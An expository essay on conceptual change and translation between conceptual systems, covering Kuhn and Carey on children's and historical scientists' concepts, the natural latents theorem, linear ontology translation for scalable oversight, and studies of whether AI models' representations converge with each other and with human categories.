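A dispute about light in the 1830s suggests that supporters of rival paradigms can understand each other, although Kuhn claimed in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that they always talk at least slightly at cross-purposes. David Brewster, who favoured the particle theory of light, thought that waves couldn't explain why a gas absorbs some colours and lets very similar ones through. John Herschel defended the wave theory. Their concepts differed in ways that should produce local incommensurability, but they managed to communicate, and Brewster eventually understood Herschel's position. Psychologists have also found that people can accurately present the point of view of someone from a different culture.

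The two theories may still have had no full translation, since Brewster could have learned Herschel's concepts without translating them. But his success counts against the idea that scientists must be converted to a theory before they can understand it. It also fits the view that local incommensurability is a matter of degree, with some rival concepts much easier to learn than others.

### Is a child like a phlogiston chemist?

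According to Carey, two conceptual systems are incommensurable when the change from one to the other involves both differentiations (splits of one concept into several) and coalescences (mergers of concepts once held to be different in kind). Each system then has concepts that have no role in the other. For example, the preschooler's undifferentiated concept "not alive" has no role in adult biology, and the adult's merged concept "living thing" has no role in the preschooler's thinking. Both systems must have such concepts, because if children merely lacked some adult concepts, adults could still express everything that children think.

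One of the four objections Carey answers is that adults and preschoolers communicate perfectly well. She replies that local incommensurability leaves plenty of common ground, and that adults may understand children less well than they think. For example, Barbara Dosher thought that she and her son meant the same thing by "baby", and learned otherwise when she asked about worms.

Another objection is that psychologists describe children's ideas in adult language, so adult language must be able to express them. Carey replies that psychologists are in the same position as historians of science. Psychologists learn the child's language and then teach it to their readers.

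Critics also ask for a child's equivalent of "phlogiston", a word from an old chemical theory that has no counterpart in the new one. Carey admits that she knows of none. She replies that incommensurability doesn't require such words, because she considers Newton's and Einstein's mechanics incommensurable even though Newton's has no word that Einstein's lacks. But she concedes more than she suggests, because if children use only words that adults also use, a critic can always suggest that the child means what adults mean and is wrong about the facts.

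Children learn their words from adults, but Carey argues that they can still end up with different meanings because they have to attach those words to concepts they already have.

Khalidi notes that Carey has told us a fair amount about preschoolers' concepts in ordinary adult terms, and he offers three ways to avoid incommensurability. Sometimes the child has our concept but a false belief, as when Dosher's son thinks that worms don't have babies. Sometimes the child's word matches a different adult word, as when "alive" means "active". Sometimes we have to coin a new word, as we probably do for the child's "dead". Khalidi accepts that having to coin words for a whole group of connected concepts might justify calling them incommensurable, but he thinks that one or two new words don't.

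His treatment of "baby" is reasonable, but "active" is a poor translation of "alive". Tables are inactive, yet preschoolers don't give them as examples of things that aren't alive. If "alive" also needs a new word, then both "alive" and "dead" do, and each helps to explain the other. They would form a small group of interdefined terms like those Kuhn described, though smaller than the group Carey claims.

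Khalidi makes similar criticisms of the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studied the first words of children at about 18 months. They say "gone" when a toy disappears, but also when an ironing board collapses or they look for a peg that never existed. They say "no" when a plan fails and "more" when they want to repeat an action. Gopnik concludes that these words express concepts about the child's own plans that adult words don't match. Khalidi replies that the children may be exclaiming rather than describing, and that "more" could be short for "once more". He also suggests that they are stretching a shared concept too far, but this assumes what he needs to show, because a child can stretch our concept of "more" only if the child already has it. His other two replies are more convincing, since adults also say "no" when something goes wrong.

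These criticisms rest on Khalidi's view that two people can't partly share a concept. He argues that if a child's "baby" only partly matches ours, we can't say whether we disagree about worms, and we have no logic of partial contradiction to help us. He is right that terms must keep the same meaning throughout an argument, but this is also a reason to coin a word for the child's concept rather than use ours and treat the mismatch as a mistake. The five-year-old's reasoning about steel and aluminium on a balance makes sense only if "heavy" stays a single concept, whatever an adult calls it.

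### Reference, sense and interpretation

A modern English version of Priestley can preserve reference, so that it is about the same things as the original. It can also preserve sense, so that an argument that held together in Priestley's words still holds together in the new ones. A translation in Kuhn's strict sense does both. A reader can also interpret Priestley, which means learning his concepts well enough to use and explain them, even if no modern sentence has the same meaning as his.

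Preserving reference doesn't require interpretation. An assistant with a list that pairs Priestley's names for gases with modern ones could fetch the right flask without understanding any of his theory. Interpretation is also possible when a term refers to nothing. A historian who understood the theory could explain what Priestley expected phlogiston to do, even though phlogiston doesn't exist.

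## When one system's concepts can be computed from another's

Whether a list like the assistant's can exist for two systems of concepts depends on how each of them divides up the world.

In the simplest formal picture, a concept sorts every case into exactly one group. You can compute concept A from concept B when each of B's groups lies wholly inside one of A's. "Poodle" lies inside "dog", so if you know that an animal is a poodle, you can work out that it is a dog, but you can't work out its breed from knowing only that it is a dog.

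Four metal blocks, similar to those that Smith and colleagues gave to children, show how to measure what a label leaves out.

| Block | Volume | Weight | Compared with all four blocks | Compared with blocks of its own size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small aluminium | 10 cm³ | 27 g | light | light |
| Small steel | 10 cm³ | 78 g | light | heavy |
| Large aluminium | 100 cm³ | 270 g | heavy | light |
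| Large steel | 100 cm³ | 780 g | heavy | heavy |

Suppose someone picks a block at random and says only whether it is heavy or light compared with all four. The label reveals the block's size but not its metal. Information theory measures the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X is

H(Y | X) = −Σ P(x, y) log₂ P(y | x),

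where the sum covers every combination of values. Here the uncertainty about the metal is one bit before anyone gives the label and still one bit afterwards. Exact weight together with volume leaves none, because dividing one by the other gives either 2.7 or 7.8 grams per cubic centimetre.

In this small set, exact weight alone would identify the metal, since all four weights differ and a list could pair each with a metal. The list would fail if someone added an aluminium block of 29 cubic centimetres, which weighs 78 grams, the same as the small steel one. A translation can therefore be right in every case checked so far and still be wrong in a new one.

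### What a child's "heavy" depends on

A child with a single concept of heaviness is harder to describe this way. In Smith and colleagues' sorting task, such a child might class one steel block as steel and a larger one as aluminium, so the child's answers don't depend on density alone. A single cut-off in weight doesn't explain them either.

The answers also depend on context, such as which block the child has just put down. To compute them, an adult needs a function of the block's weight, its density and the context.

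The last two columns of the table give a simplified version. Suppose a child is equally likely to compare a block with all the others or only with blocks of the same size. An adult who knows which block the child is holding, but not which comparison the child is making, can predict the answer for the small aluminium block and the large steel one, but can only guess for the other two. The adult's uncertainty averages half a bit across the four blocks, and it disappears if the adult also knows the comparison.

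Translating in the other direction is harder. An adult who hears "heavy" about an unseen block, without knowing the comparison, should think it three times as likely to be steel as aluminium. That leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the metal, only slightly less than with no answer. But an adult who hears the child's answer in both contexts, and knows which is which, can work out both the block's size and its metal. This is difficult with real children because nobody has a complete list of the contexts that matter.

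### Two agents who predict the same things

So far, the translator has known how both systems group things. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask what an agent can guarantee about another agent's concepts without having seen them. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model that assigns probabilities to what they might observe. Each model also contains latent variables, which are quantities the agent infers rather than observes directly.

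Alice and Bob agree to divide their observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as photographs of the same bicycle from the left and from the right. They also agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but they may still explain these observations with completely different latent variables.

The theorem uses two conditions:

- **Mediation.** A latent variable L mediates between X₁ and X₂ if, for someone who knows L, neither part gives any further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) P(X₂ | L). For example, early rolls of a loaded die help you predict later rolls, but only because they reveal how the die is loaded. If you already know that, they don't help.
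- **Redundancy.** L is redundant if each part alone is enough to work it out, so that L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). The colour of a bicycle is redundant if you can read it off either photograph.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that a variable that mediates always determines a variable that is redundant. For the exact case, let Bob's variable mediate between the photographs, and let Alice's variable be the bicycle's colour. Suppose that, given some value of Bob's variable, the bicycle is red with probability p and green with probability 1 − p. The photographs are independent given that value, so the probability that one shows red and the other green is 2p(1 − p). But the bicycle has only one colour, so the two photographs always show the same colour. The probability must therefore be zero, so p is either 0 or 1. Bob's variable thus determines the colour, though it may also contain other information.

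Alice can therefore be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's if hers is redundant and his mediates. She can't be sure without redundancy, because Bob may use any variable that mediates, including X₁ itself. X₁ mediates because someone who knows it has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. If Bob uses X₁, Alice's variable is a function of his only if she can compute it from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so she must be able to compute it from X₂ alone as well.

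Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a natural latent if it both mediates and is redundant. They prove that if Alice's variable mediates, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's exactly when it is a natural latent. Without the assumption that it mediates, as a commenter points out in the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents*, Alice's variable could be a constant, which is a function of everything and carries no information. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each variable is a function of the other, and they differ only in how they label the same groups.

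Few things meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. If Bob's variable misses mediation by ε₁ bits and Alice's misses redundancy by ε₂ bits, then Bob's leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about hers. In their example, Carol tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000, with every possible bias equally likely beforehand, and notes which side came up more often in the first batch. Unless the coin is close to fair, the second batch nearly always has the same majority, so knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. Since the coin's bias mediates exactly between the batches, it leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. The reverse doesn't hold, because you can learn little about how biased the coin is from knowing that heads won.

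Researchers also use a weaker condition than redundancy, which requires only that each of L, X₁ and X₂ mediates between the other two. *Redux*, posted in August 2026, proved that if a variable meets this weaker condition, then one that meets the redundancy condition also exists, at least approximately. The new proof followed the discovery of an error in an earlier one.

### Temperature and total heat

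Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a container. X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas, each small compared with the container but full of molecules. The speeds of the molecules in either chunk give a precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Collisions between molecules scramble all the other details, so given the temperature, one chunk doesn't help predict the other. Temperature therefore also mediates between them, which makes it a natural latent to a very good approximation.

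Whether total heat also qualifies depends on what the agents know about the amount of gas. For helium, the total heat (in the older sense of the energy a body contains) is

U = (3/2)nRT,

where n is the amount of gas in moles, R is a constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. One mole of helium weighs four grams. If everyone knows that the container holds four grams, the total heat is always about 12.5 joules for every kelvin. Total heat and temperature are then two scales for the same thing, and total heat is a natural latent too.

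Total heat isn't redundant if nobody knows the amount of gas or the size of the container, because you can tell from a chunk of the gas how hot and dense it is, but not how much more gas there is.

Suppose instead that everyone knows the container's size but not the amount of gas. Multiplying a chunk's density by the container's volume gives the amount, so the total heat can be computed from each chunk. But the total heat no longer mediates between the chunks, because they aren't independent given the total. Four grams of helium at 300 kelvins and eight grams at 150 kelvins both contain about 3,700 joules, so someone who knows only the total can't tell which gas is in the container. Finding that one chunk is hot and thin would show them that the other is too.

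In this last case, temperature doesn't fully mediate between the chunks either, because they also share an unknown density. The natural latent is temperature and density together. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, acknowledges that nearly all of its examples involve subtleties like this.

The gas example also suggests why a single concept such as the Florentines' "degree of heat" could work for so long. While the amount and kind of material stay the same, heat and temperature rise and fall together, so combining them in one concept leads to no wrong predictions. The difference between them shows up when someone compares different amounts or substances, as Black did with water and mercury.

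The same reasoning applies to the four blocks. If you cut a steel block into pieces, its density is redundant across them because you can find it from any piece. The block's total weight isn't redundant, since you can't find it from a single piece. Young children who think that a small enough piece weighs nothing would not expect to find density in a crumb of steel. Their predictions differ from an adult's, so the theorem can't connect their concept to the adult's concept of density in this way.

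### What the theorem takes for granted

The requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is hard to meet. According to a reply in the discussion of *Natural Latents*, the theorem can fail when the agents' predictions agree only approximately. A version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis, avoids this problem. For ordinary agents the problem is still serious, since people often want an AI system because it predicts better than they do.

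Conceptual change usually brings new predictions too, but Alice and Bob have to agree only about the observations that the theorem uses. Boerhaave and Black disagreed about how much heat various substances contain, but both accepted that thermometers in different parts of an unheated room settle at the same reading. If they would also have assigned the same probabilities to the possible readings, the theorem applies to those readings. Whatever Boerhaave used to explain why the readings match must then determine the temperature. This supports Norsen's view that people with rival theories of heat could talk about the same temperature, though it doesn't show that they drew the same conclusions from that temperature.

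Alice and Bob must also divide their observations in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a loaded die. One roll reveals very little about how the die is loaded, so if each roll counts as a separate observation, the loading isn't redundant. If the rolls are grouped into two batches of 500, either batch gives a good estimate of the loading, which is then approximately a natural latent. Two agents who agree about every roll could therefore disagree about which variables are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to find out which parts of the world the other's words refer to.

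The diamond in the vault shows a more worrying limit. If a glass copy looks the same to every camera, no picture reveals whether the stone is genuine, so "the diamond is genuine" isn't redundant across the pictures. A commenter on the theorem notes more generally that people often care about things that typical sensors don't reveal. The theorem offers no guarantee in these cases, and they are the cases that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is about.

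Wentworth and Lorell also deal with one latent variable at a time, but concepts usually come in groups. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers many variables at once. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of it. The summary's example is a set of points in four clusters, which fall into two groups. One agent might record where each cluster's centre is, and another how far that centre lies from the centre of its group. Converting the second record into the first requires knowing where the group is. In condensation, two agents' variables match under ideal conditions, but only if you take each variable together with the more general ones above it. Kuhn's interdefined terms also have to be taken together, but in condensation the whole set then translates exactly.

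### When a function exists but doesn't help

The theorem guarantees less than it seems to, because Bob's variable may be X₁ itself. In the gas example, Bob might have no concept of temperature and just memorise the position and speed of every molecule in one chunk. Alice's temperature is still a function of what Bob has memorised, but here the theorem guarantees only that the temperature could be computed from the raw data.

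Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive argument, not a theorem, for expecting better from real systems. Every variable that mediates contains at least the information in the natural latent, so the natural latent is the smallest such variable. A system with limited room for passing on information should therefore tend to represent something close to it.

Even when one variable determines another, the function that connects them may be too complex to find. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but working them out can take an impractical amount of computing. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, consider this problem for a future experiment in which isolated communities of AI agents would each develop their own mathematics. A system comparing the communities' concepts would have limited time and computing power, which would limit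 the translations it could construct and check. Hadari and Koberda point out that failing to find a translation doesn't show that two concepts differ.

Hadari and Koberda also say what a translation has to preserve besides information. Let τ be the translation, Γ a set of premises and φ a conclusion. They require that

φ follows from Γ in one system if and only if τ(φ) follows from τ(Γ) in the other.

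Translating a statement into the other language and back should also give something equivalent to the original. They call this an idealised requirement and apply it only to the parts of the two languages that the translation covers.

An adult's translation of the child's reasoning about the balance fails this requirement because it has to switch from weight to density partway through. Given the context, the function gets every answer right but doesn't preserve the argument.

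Two communities could accept equivalent statements throughout and still think about them differently. Hadari and Koberda note that the communities might rely on different examples, conjectures and failed attempts, which a translation of their accepted statements would leave out.

### Translation by weighted sums

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, look for a much simpler kind of function. They want to learn what people value from their ratings of an AI system's behaviour, even when the people misunderstand what the system did. They represent an ontology as a list of features, with a number for how strongly each feature is present in a given course of events. A linear ontology translation computes every feature in the person's list as a fixed weighted sum of the features in the AI system's list:

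λ(person) = Ψ λ(AI),

where Ψ is a table of weights that stays the same for every course of events.

One of their examples is a simulated hand that moves around a grid of four squares and can press a button. The detailed description has 16 possible arrangements of hand and button and five possible actions, which makes 80 combinations. A person who doesn't care about the scene's orientation only needs to know whether the hand is on the button, next to it or diagonally opposite. If we also treat mirror-image actions as the same, 11 combinations remain. The translator finds how often each of the 11 occurs by adding up the counts for the detailed combinations that belong to it. This is the partition picture again, with weights of one and zero. The translation loses information about the scene's orientation, which can't be recovered from the 11 counts.

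Even a simple function may not be a weighted sum. Density is weight divided by volume, and no weighted sum of the two equals it. But if a system represents the logarithms of weight and volume, subtracting the second from the first gives the logarithm of density. Whether a linear translation exists can therefore depend on how the system represents the quantities. Similarly, for the hundred-position orbit networks, a simple formula gives force, but a weighted sum recovered it only roughly.

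Lang and Forré also want the same weights to translate a person's mistaken beliefs. Suppose a reviewer misses a security hole in some code. A version of the AI system that imitates the reviewer should represent the code as secure, and the weights should translate that representation into the reviewer's belief. To get such a version, they suggest prompting the system to think like a typical evaluator or using a less capable version from earlier in its training, but they call this the most speculative part of their proposal.

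Unlike the natural latents theorem, this approach needs no agreement about predictions, and it limits the translation to a form researchers can search for. But Lang and Forré assume that an exact linear translation exists for a sufficiently capable system. Their main evidence is the success of sparse autoencoders, tools that convert a network's internal activity into features people can often interpret. An exact translation also requires the system to know everything a human concept depends on. For instance, if "true" is one of the person's concepts, the system has to know which mathematical conjectures are true. Lang and Forré thought that only a vastly superhuman system could settle the Riemann hypothesis. Hadari and Koberda report that Levent Alpöge and the AI system Claude proved it in November 2026.

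### The kinds of change compared

The next table applies these distinctions to each kind of conceptual change and includes a change of belief for comparison. The two middle columns show whether someone with one set of concepts can work out how the other set applies to particular cases. The last column also considers whether arguments survive, because they may not, even when someone can work out how the concepts apply. In coalescence, for example, anyone who can recognise animals and plants can pick out the living things, but the six-year-olds in Carey's experiment still didn't expect living things in particular to share a newly discovered property.

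| Kind of change | Example | Old from new | New from old | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of belief only | Whales turn out to be mammals | Yes | Yes | Exact |
| Enrichment | "Dog" gains collies and poodles | Yes | No | Lossy in one direction |
| Coalescence | Natural and violent motion become motion | Only if other concepts still mark the difference | Yes | Lossy in one direction; the old reasons for the distinction have to be learned |
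| A property becomes a relation | Weight comes to depend on an attracting body | Yes, for a fixed place | Only for that place | Dependent on context, which is usually easy to supply |
| Change at a concept's core | "Baby" changes from a small, helpless animal to an animal's offspring | In familiar cases | In familiar cases | Nearly exact until an unusual case such as worms comes up |
| Change of basic category | Heat changes from a substance to a process | Yes, for measured amounts | Yes, for measured amounts | Exact for amounts; explanations have to be learned |
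| Strong differentiation | Heaviness becomes weight and density | Only with the context | Only from answers in several known contexts | Dependent on context; arguments have to be learned |
| Change in a group of interdefined terms | Phlogiston chemistry gives way to oxygen chemistry | Case by case | Case by case | Possible in full only by learning the other system |

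## Whether AI and human concepts differ in these ways

Anyone who expects an AI system's beliefs to be as hard to translate as Priestley's chemistry is relying on four claims:

1. AI systems have concepts.
2. Some of their concepts differ from human ones.
3. The differences are of the kinds that psychologists and historians have found between people.
4. Translation fails for an AI system wherever it failed for people who differed in the same way.

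Rane and colleagues nearly make the whole argument. Besides their two physicists, they mention young children who think that a tall, thin glass holds more liquid than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. One of their machine examples is an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures.

If the classifier calls a dog in the snow a wolf, the error could have any of three explanations. The classifier may have had no concept of a wolf, or a single concept that merged wolves with snow. It may also have represented wolves and snow separately and relied on snow because it is easier to spot, much as children used size as a rough guide to weight.

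### What the unit of a machine concept is

A concept has to pick things out and support inferences about them. If a probe can read force from a network trained on orbits, that shows at most that the network picks out force, not that it supports inferences about force. Researchers also disagree about which part of a network to examine.

The smallest candidate for an AI concept is the neuron, a unit that outputs a single number. Researchers generally think most neurons mix unrelated concepts, so they built sparse autoencoders to separate a network's activity into cleaner features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this step may be unnecessary. In the language models tested, explaining the model's behaviour took no more neurons than autoencoder features.

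If this holds for other models, the claim that AI systems have concepts becomes easier to defend, because researchers could list the candidates one by one. It is weaker evidence about whether those concepts are the same as human ones. Researchers usually decide what a neuron represents by looking at what activates it, and that method has the same weakness as Barbara Dosher's first questions to her son, which made "baby" seem to have one clear meaning until she asked about worms.

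*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a version of this difficulty that philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a neuron responds to diamonds and also to good glass copies. It might represent diamonds and respond to the copies by mistake, or it might represent "diamond or glass copy" and make no mistake. A record of what activates the neuron isn't enough to tell which is true. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in particular tasks.

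Votsis, in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, avoids the problem by comparing concepts through their extensions, the sets of things they apply to. Astronomers, for example, split the ancient concept of a wandering star into planets, satellites and stars, and grouped the Sun with the fixed stars. Votsis treats this splitting and merging as changes to extensions, and thinks that people who study science and people who build networks could borrow each other's methods. Extensions are convenient because researchers can check them in a network. But two concepts can have nearly the same extension and different cores. Also, many of the features Votsis discusses are input variables, which people usually choose before training.

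### Do different models arrive at the same concepts?

If every capable system ended up with the same concepts, there would be little to translate. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2024 with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether the networks learn from text, pictures or sound.

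Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with captions. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same for each caption. For every item, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and calculated the share that the two models had in common:

score = (number of shared neighbours) / k, with k = 10.

More capable language models had higher scores, but the scores were modest. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with one vision model and one language model and got 0.135, which means the two shared between one and two neighbours out of ten on average. Chance alone would give about 0.01.

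Koepke and colleagues then searched for neighbours among 15 million items, and the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Vision and language models agreed less with each other because a larger collection offers each of them closer matches. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, so the two models agree. Among millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection's size, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew.

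In a test on another set of pictures, longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, although the captions went up to 500. The researchers also ranked all pairs of pictures by similarity in each model and compared the rankings. Agreement between a vision model and a language model was only 51–58% as high as agreement between two vision models. On a measure dominated by the broadest differences, it was 83–92% as high.

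Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Most of their results fit this, but one shows that the disagreement isn't confined to fine detail. When they ranked only pictures from the same category, agreement was 77–85% of the vision models' level, higher than for the whole set.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different fault in the evidence. Similarity scores tend to rise with the size of the networks, even for networks that have nothing in common. Larger networks represent each picture with a longer list of numbers, and when the lists are long compared with the number of pictures, some of the numbers correlate by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Larger networks have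 more layers, which gives more chances for a high score by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had a random one, and recalculated the score many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled sets exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s is below τ. For example, if τ is 0.25 and two models score 0.30, the corrected score is only about 0.07. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are near which, though not on how far apart they are. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so what survives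 the correction is again the agreement that a car is a car.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, were more alike (with a similarity score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Gröger and colleagues found that size inflates this measure, among others, so the exact gap may not mean much. The result still shows that two networks can score highly without sharing any learned concept. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the question, which come before those that determine the answer, and on hard problems that they failed to solve.

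There may be no single answer to whether models converge. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats each measure as a separate test and describes what two models share as the set of tests they pass together. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures differ in both scale and what they compare, so results from different measures are hard to compare.

None of these scores measures whether one model's concepts can be computed from another's. Of the four metal blocks, the small steel one is closest to the small aluminium one by weight, but to the large steel one by density. A system that arranged the blocks by weight would therefore give them different neighbours from one that arranged them by density, but if the first system also recorded volume, anyone could calculate the second system's arrangement from it. Shared neighbours also don't guarantee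 translation, because two systems can treat familiar things alike but a glass diamond differently.

The car example looks like what research on children calls enrichment, but in a different direction for each model. Both models have a category of cars, and each has added finer groups that cut across the other's. "Car" would then translate easily, but "car in this pose" might not. The studies measure only which items lie close together, so they don't show whether "car" supports the same inferences in both models.

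### Comparing categories with people's

Agreement between models would not show that either model agrees with people. Vision models learn from photographs that people took, and language models learn from text that people wrote, so the models could have much in common for that reason alone.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared language models with people directly. They used three classic psychological studies from the 1970s, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. People in these studies judged, for example, how good an example of a bird a robin is. The researchers then used k-means, a standard algorithm, to cluster the items based on the numbers that more than 40 language models use to represent the words. They set the number of clusters to match the number of human categories.

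The agreement score is 1 when the groups are identical and 0 when they match no better than chance. The models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times larger. So models and people broadly agree, though far from completely, about what is furniture and what is a bird.

Agreement was much weaker within the categories. People think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model's representation of "bird" worked the same way, "robin" should lie closer to it than "penguin". The correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.15 for most models that generate text, and 0.38 for BERT.

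This could mean that models have the category of birds without the human sense of a typical bird. It could also mean that closeness is a poor measure of that sense. People gave considered ratings, whereas the correlation uses the numbers a model looks up for a word before processing any context. Shani and colleagues also tried the deeper layers that best separated the categories, and the correlations there tended to be even weaker, which makes the second explanation less likely. They did not ask the models for ratings, the way the psychologists had asked people.

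A score of 0.55 also doesn't show the kind of difference. The score could be lower because the model merges furniture with vehicles, splits furniture into two groups, or puts heavy furniture with heavy vehicles and light with light. Calculating the remaining uncertainty, H(Y | X), in both directions would help separate these cases. If a model only merges human categories, the human category always determines the model's group. If it only splits them, the model's group always determines the human category. If the categories cross-cut, neither determines the other. But because the number of clusters was fixed in advance, a merger in one place forces a split elsewhere, so almost any difference in this experiment would look like cross-cutting.

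Shani and colleagues conclude more broadly that language models compress information efficiently while people keep richer and less efficient categories. Their evidence is a score that penalises groups whose members lie far apart in the model's representation. K-means chooses clusters to keep that distance small, so its clusters had an advantage over human categories. The conclusion may be right, but this score is weak support for it.

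### Networks with a known right answer

Researchers can say exactly which concept a model ought to have in a board game or a simulated solar system, though not for most words. Vafa and colleagues used such settings to measure splitting and merging separately.

Their method starts with the true states, such as all possible positions in Othello. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random and train a network briefly on a few examples. They then see how it labels sequences of moves that weren't in that training, and repeat this with new random labels. One score measures how reliably the network gives the same label to two sequences that lead to the same position, so it is low if the network splits one position into several. The other measures how well the network keeps different positions apart, so it is low if the network merges them. Both scores are 1 for a network that follows the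 true positions and 0 for an uninformative one.

A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on the first measure, for splitting, and 0.62 on the second, for merging. A similar network without that earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict moves left splitting almost unchanged and made merging worse. Merging also became worse in all four other kinds of network tested.

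A player can work out the legal moves from the position, but not the position from the legal moves, which are what the networks mostly rely on. In this respect the network has the coarser concept and the player the finer one, as with a two-year-old who has "dog" and an adult who also has "collie". Translation from the network to the player loses information but doesn't distort it. But a network with a purely coarser concept would have a splitting score of 1, and the score of 0.70 means that the network also separates sequences that lead to the same position. Its concept could cross-cut the player's, or it could have no settled grouping at all, and the two scores would look the same in either case.

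The planetary network of Vafa and colleagues did badly in both ways. The researchers trained it on ten million simulated sequences, then gave it 100 new tasks that each depended in a simple way on the planets' masses, speeds and positions. It made similar predictions for very different situations and different predictions for very similar ones. In one of the force laws they recovered from it, force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. This is not a plausible alternative to Newton's law. It looks most like diSessa's fragments, except that a fragment such as "more effort brings more result" makes sense by itself.

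The result is less informative about concepts of force because Liu and colleagues found that this network had a poor map of space. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and at the start of training it had no information that symbol 3,000 was next to symbol 3,001. After training, the best weighted sum recovered a planet's coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit fell into four blurred clumps. Force depends on distance, so a network that locates planets this poorly is unlikely to find the law. It may have had no concept of force to mistranslate, just as some three-year-olds have no concept of density.

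The networks of Liu and colleagues that contained ellipses are a better example of a different ontology, but the difference is mild because the elliptical and Newtonian descriptions can be computed exactly from each other. Two successive positions give a planet's location and speed, which determine the whole ellipse because the sun's pull follows the same law in every simulation. The ellipse and the planet's current place on it give the distance to the sun, and so the force. This translation would stop working in a system with two suns, where Newton's law still gives the force but the planet's path is no longer an ellipse. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network that only continues curves would also stop predicting well there.

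### Networks as models of a child's development

Psychologists used neural networks to study conceptual development long before language models existed. In *Semantic Cognition* (2004), Timothy Rogers and James McClelland trained a small network on facts about plants and animals. Given an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", the network had to produce the right properties, such as "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". At first it distinguished plants from animals but represented the members of each group in nearly the same way. It then separated birds from fish, and only later canaries from robins. Rogers and McClelland called this progressive differentiation, and children's categories often develop in the same order.

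Andrew Saxe, McClelland and Surya Ganguli explained the order mathematically in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019). They studied a simplified network that only adds and multiplies. It learns distinctions one after another, each in a time roughly proportional to 1/s, where s measures how much of the pattern in the data the distinction accounts for. The network learns the difference between plants and animals early, because it affects many items and properties and so has a large s, and learns the difference between a canary and a robin late, because it affects only two items.

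The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. A network that has learned what animals are generally like, but little about particular ones, will for a while classify worms as having bones. It applies the general pattern too widely and later learns the exception. The boy who thought that worms don't have babies made a similar-looking mistake, but Carey's explanation is that he meant something else by "baby".

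These networks differentiate concepts only in the weak sense. In the simplified network, each distinction grows to its full strength and then stays, so "animal" remains after "bird" and "canary" have appeared, just as "dog" remains after someone learns "collie". Strong differentiation requires losing the old concept, which a network of this kind can't do as long as its data stay the same.

Rogers and McClelland also discuss Carey's examples, arguing that a network can regroup items when properties that matter in many situations come to outweigh superficial ones. This goes beyond enrichment, but the network is sorting the same items differently, whereas a child who separates weight from density starts using two quantities instead of one.

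Something similar happens in a modern language model. Shani and colleagues examined 57 stages in the training of OLMo, a model with seven billion parameters. Agreement with human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps, then improved slowly over the remaining 450,000 or so. During the slow phase, the layer that best separated the categories changed from the 29th to the 23rd. They call this a reorganisation, but agreement with human categories didn't fall while it happened, so the network seems to have moved its categories to an earlier layer without replacing them. A real conceptual change in one category could still have gone unnoticed, because the score is an average over 34 categories.

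### Learning the words from adults

The most common reason for expecting AI concepts to match ours is that language models learn from human text. Carey had to answer the same kind of objection when she argued that children's concepts differ from adults'.

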